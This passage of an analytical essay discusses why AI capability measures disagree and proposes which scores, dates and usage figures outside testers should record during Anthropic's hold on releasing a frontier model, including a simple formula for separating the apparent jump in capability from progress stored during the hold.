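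The burst is also missing from two other measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI. METR's researchers suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the measures disagree because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a more basic reason to expect such gaps. Pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A sevenfold acceleration in one measure can therefore coexist with steady progress in what people can do with the models.

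### Anthropic's current hold

A better test is now under way. In the essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it improved its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the essay, but its headline conflates the release pause with the separate delay in pretraining. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also conflates the two. It reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% after the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the measures to ruin the business.

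The release hold has no set end date and will end when Anthropic judges its classifiers good enough, as happened with the hold on Mythos-class models. This time, people outside the company can decide what to record before the hold ends.

The most useful record would be the hidden model's test scores on the day the hold began and again on the day of release, together with the best public scores on those two days. Call the hidden model's scores H₀ and H₁ and the best public scores P₀ and P₁. The jump that the public sees is then

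H₁ − P₁ = (H₀ − P₀) + (H₁ − H₀) − (P₁ − P₀)

The first bracket is the lead the model would have had if Anthropic had released it immediately. The second is how much Anthropic improved the model during the hold, and the third is how much rivals improved the best public model in the same period. Suppose the model starts four points ahead, improves by two, and the best public model improves by three. The public then sees a jump of three points, which people will probably call a burst, although an immediate release would have produced a jump of four. Only the second bracket is stored progress. It seems to have been small for Mythos, but nobody published the scores needed to calculate it.

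Testers should measure these scores with the safeguards on and report them by subject, because the average can rise even if the classifiers block all the capabilities that were the reason for holding the model back. They should also use several kinds of test, because a single measure can easily suggest a burst that others don't, as OpenAI's loss figures show.

To find out whether research speeds up, we need to know when Anthropic's staff got full use of the restricted model, which may be well before the public release. We could then compare the pace of the company's next few models with its own trend before the hold and with other developers' progress over the same months. The pretraining delay will make this harder because it could end in January, at about the same time as the release hold. Anthropic is also moving staff to safety work. If its next models improve unusually fast or slowly,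 nobody will be able to tell which of the three changes was responsible unless the company publishes the dates of each.

Daily counts of tokens served by each model would measure use far better than quarterly revenue, especially alongside prices, usage limits and the share of requests that the classifiers divert. A rise that stops exactly at a usage limit is a sign that chips are scarce. Anthropic has already given three outside organisations, METR, SecureBio and Accenture, what it calls "employee-like access" to its models. They could collect most of these figures, provided that Anthropic lets them publish more than it let METR publish in November.
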